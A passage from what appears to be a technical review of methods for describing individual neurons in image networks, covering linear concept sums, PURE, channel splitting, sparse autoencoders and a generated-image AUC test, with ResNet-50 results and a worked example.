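$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the image. It can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well text matches an image.

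The aim was to explain the whole range of activations, because experiments showed that strong activations account for only part of a neuron's effect. The experiments set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on ImageNet images. On average, the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top 10 per cent for 31 per cent.

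To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first fit a sum over the whole vocabulary, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then build a shorter sum one concept at a time. At each step they try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would add too little. The process takes about four seconds per neuron. They fit the sum on 70 per cent of the images and test it on a separate 20 per cent, a safeguard that the studies of compositional explanations lack.

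Covering a wider range of activations reveals a second role for neuron 136 of the ResNet-50. Its largest weights are 2.78 for snowmobile, 2.60 for ski and 1.97 for sled, but the explanation also includes dog-like animals, which dominate at lower activations. The earlier methods in the comparison reported only snow. The two roles may be related, since sled dogs often appear in pictures of snow.

Across all neurons in the ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, the predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with SigLIP and 0.29 with human labels, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection. A correlation of 0.38 means the prediction accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. On a scale where 0 is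 no better than using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect, the SigLIP version scored 0.07 and the earlier methods about 0.02.

The paper argues that sums of descriptions are better than formulas because sums can predict the strength of a response and are faster to find. That may be true, but the paper did not score any compositional explanations, so its experiments don't show whether sums are better.

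The constructed neuron illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of a weighted sum. Let the activation be 1 where the neuron fires and 0 elsewhere, and treat each location as a separate image. The weights with the smallest squared error are then 3/7 each for "table" and "lamp" and 1/7 each for "dining room" and "bedroom".

| Location | Predicted activation | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|
| Table in a dining room, or lamp in a bedroom | 4/7 = 0.57 | 1 |
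| Table or lamp elsewhere | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0 |
| Dining room or bedroom without the object | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0 |

All 100 firing locations get a higher prediction than any silent one, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two groups perfectly. No incremental formula over the same four concepts can do that. But the predictions are poor. A table outside a dining room gets three quarters of the value of a table inside one, although the neuron doesn't fire for it. The sum also predicts 4/7 for a table in a bedroom, because it can't represent which object belongs with which room.

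A negative weight could partly replace AND NOT, but it would lower the prediction wherever the concept appears, even where it doesn't overlap the others. Linear explanations also lose information about location. Oikarinen and Weng average each activation map into one number per image, so their method can't distinguish a white table from a brown table beside a white wall.

### Splitting the neuron itself

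Another approach is to check which neurons in the preceding layer activate the neuron. If it detects vertical rails, mostly the same neurons should activate it for a cradle and for a fire escape, but if it detects the two objects separately, different neurons should.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this difference to sort a neuron's most activating images. For each of the top 100 images, they estimate how much every neuron in the preceding layer contributed. They multiply that neuron's activation by the effect a small change in the activation would have on the neuron above. K-means then divides the 100 lists of contributions into two groups. Each group defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image goes to the group whose contributions are most similar to its own.

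PURE was applied to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. One neuron was activated by pictures of both lipstick and boars, and PURE separated the two. For a wider test, each image was cropped to the part that mattered to the neuron, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, was used to measure how similar the crops were. PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on the activations of the neuron's own layer, and almost as distinct as those from DINOv2, a large image model that grouped the crops by appearance.

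The contributions work better than the whole layer's activations because they are specific to the neuron. Neuron 1028, for example, responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its images may also contain boats or aeroplanes, which change the layer's activations even if they have nothing to do with this neuron. Like PRISM, though, PURE fixes the number of groups in advance, so it divides even a neuron with one meaning into two.

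In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) test whether a neuron needs splitting and then change the network. They look for neurons that contribute to at least two image classes and average the contributions from the preceding layer for each class. If the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5, they count the neuron as polysemantic. Neuron 1660 of a ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, has a similarity of 0.47. This is only just below the cut-off, so the number of neurons counted as polysemantic could depend heavily on where the cut-off is set.

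They then insert an extra layer in which three new channels replace the neuron. Let $A$ be the input that matters mainly for clocks, $B$ the input that matters mainly for cauliflowers, and $R$ everything else. The new channels receive $A+R$, $B+R$ and $R$, and the next layer combines them as

$$(A+R) + (B+R) - R = A + B + R.$$

The result is the original neuron's input, so the network's output stays the same. Averaged over all the neurons that Hesse and colleagues split, the channel for the first class had 114 per cent of the original activation on images of that class, and the other channel had −9 per cent. On images of the second class, the matching channel had 125 per cent and the other −21 per cent. The split therefore separates the two chosen classes fairly well, but the procedure handles only two classes at a time and relies on class labels to define the concepts. If a neuron responds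 to two concepts within one class, such as the tables and lamps in a photograph of a hotel suite, the procedure can't separate them.

### Why sparse autoencoders answer a different question

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find the features of a whole layer, not to describe what one neuron responds to. An ideal autoencoder for the pentagon network would find its five features, but these alone would not explain when the first hidden value exceeds 0.6. A researcher would also need to know the weight of each feature in that value and which combinations of features occur.

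An autoencoder's features also come without names, so each one still needs a description. In PRISM's benchmark, descriptions of autoencoder features scored lower than descriptions of neurons, but the comparison is weak because the two came from different language models. Hesse and colleagues add that an autoencoder only approximates the original activations, while their split reproduces them exactly. The approximation may be acceptable to someone who wants to know what a layer represents, but for someone studying one neuron, the features at best provide better terms for describing it.

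### What each method gives up

A formula makes a precise claim about every location in the dataset, and each of the alternatives loses some of that precision.

| Method | Location in the input | AND and AND NOT | Score for the whole description | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional explanation | Every pixel | Both, within the incremental form | IoU | Usually three concepts, sometimes ten |
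| PRISM | Marked tokens guide the wording, but the scores use whole texts | Only as far as the wording expresses them | None, since it scores each phrase separately | Five phrases |
| Linear explanation | Lost | No AND, and only a rough substitute for AND NOT | Correlation on new images | Up to ten weighted concepts |
| PURE | Shown in cropped images | None | None, only how distinct the groups are | Two or more sets of pictures |
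| Splitting the channel | Kept in the new channels' activation maps | None | None, only how cleanly the channels separate | Two class names |

The lack of an overall score matters most for PRISM, because it is meant to capture everything a neuron does. Five accurate phrases could still cover only a small part of what the neuron does. One could collect new texts that strongly activate the neuron and count how many fit at least one phrase. This would measure roughly what activation coverage measures for a formula.

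### Testing a description with generated images

PRISM's description score adapts a test for image networks that *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced. A text-to-image model draws 50 pictures of the described concept, using a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. The test compares the neuron's average activation on these pictures with its activation on a control set of real photographs. As in PRISM, the score is a share of pairs. Each pair has one generated picture and one real photograph, and the score, called AUC in *CoSy*, is the share in which the generated picture activates the neuron more.

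They checked the test on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are known. The correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, INVERT scored 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. MILAN, a network trained to describe image regions, often produces vague phrases such as "white areas". These are hard to turn into images, so the image generator may account for part of MILAN's low score.

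INVERT can build logical formulas, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to one concept in their test. They described Mu and Andreas's method but did not score it. The test therefore gives no evidence on whether a longer formula describes a neuron better than a single label.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested CLIP-Dissect on the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the neurons' activations. This is compatible with the AUC of 0.95, because AUC is high if pictures of the described concept activate the neuron more than most photographs do. The correlation also falls when the neuron responds to things the description leaves out.

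Suppose 1 per cent of the control photographs show a table in a dining room, another 1 per cent show a lamp in a bedroom, and the constructed neuron responds equally strongly to both. Generated pictures of tables in dining rooms would all activate it, and 98 per cent of the control photographs would not. The description "table in a dining room" would therefore have an AUC of at least 0.98, although it omits half of the neuron's behaviour. A description of any one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings can get an almost perfect AUC, and PRISM's description score has the same limitation.

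Generated pictures could still be very useful for testing formulas, because they can show combinations that the dataset lacks. It would be better to generate each combination separately, including those the formula excludes, because a prompt taken directly from "(table OR chair) AND dining room" would probably produce pictures with both tables and chairs. A researcher could generate the missing tables in bedrooms for the constructed neuron, or a ball pit in a dining room to test "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The researcher would have to keep the full activation map, since an average over the whole picture could not show whether the neuron was responding to the ball pit or to something else in the room.
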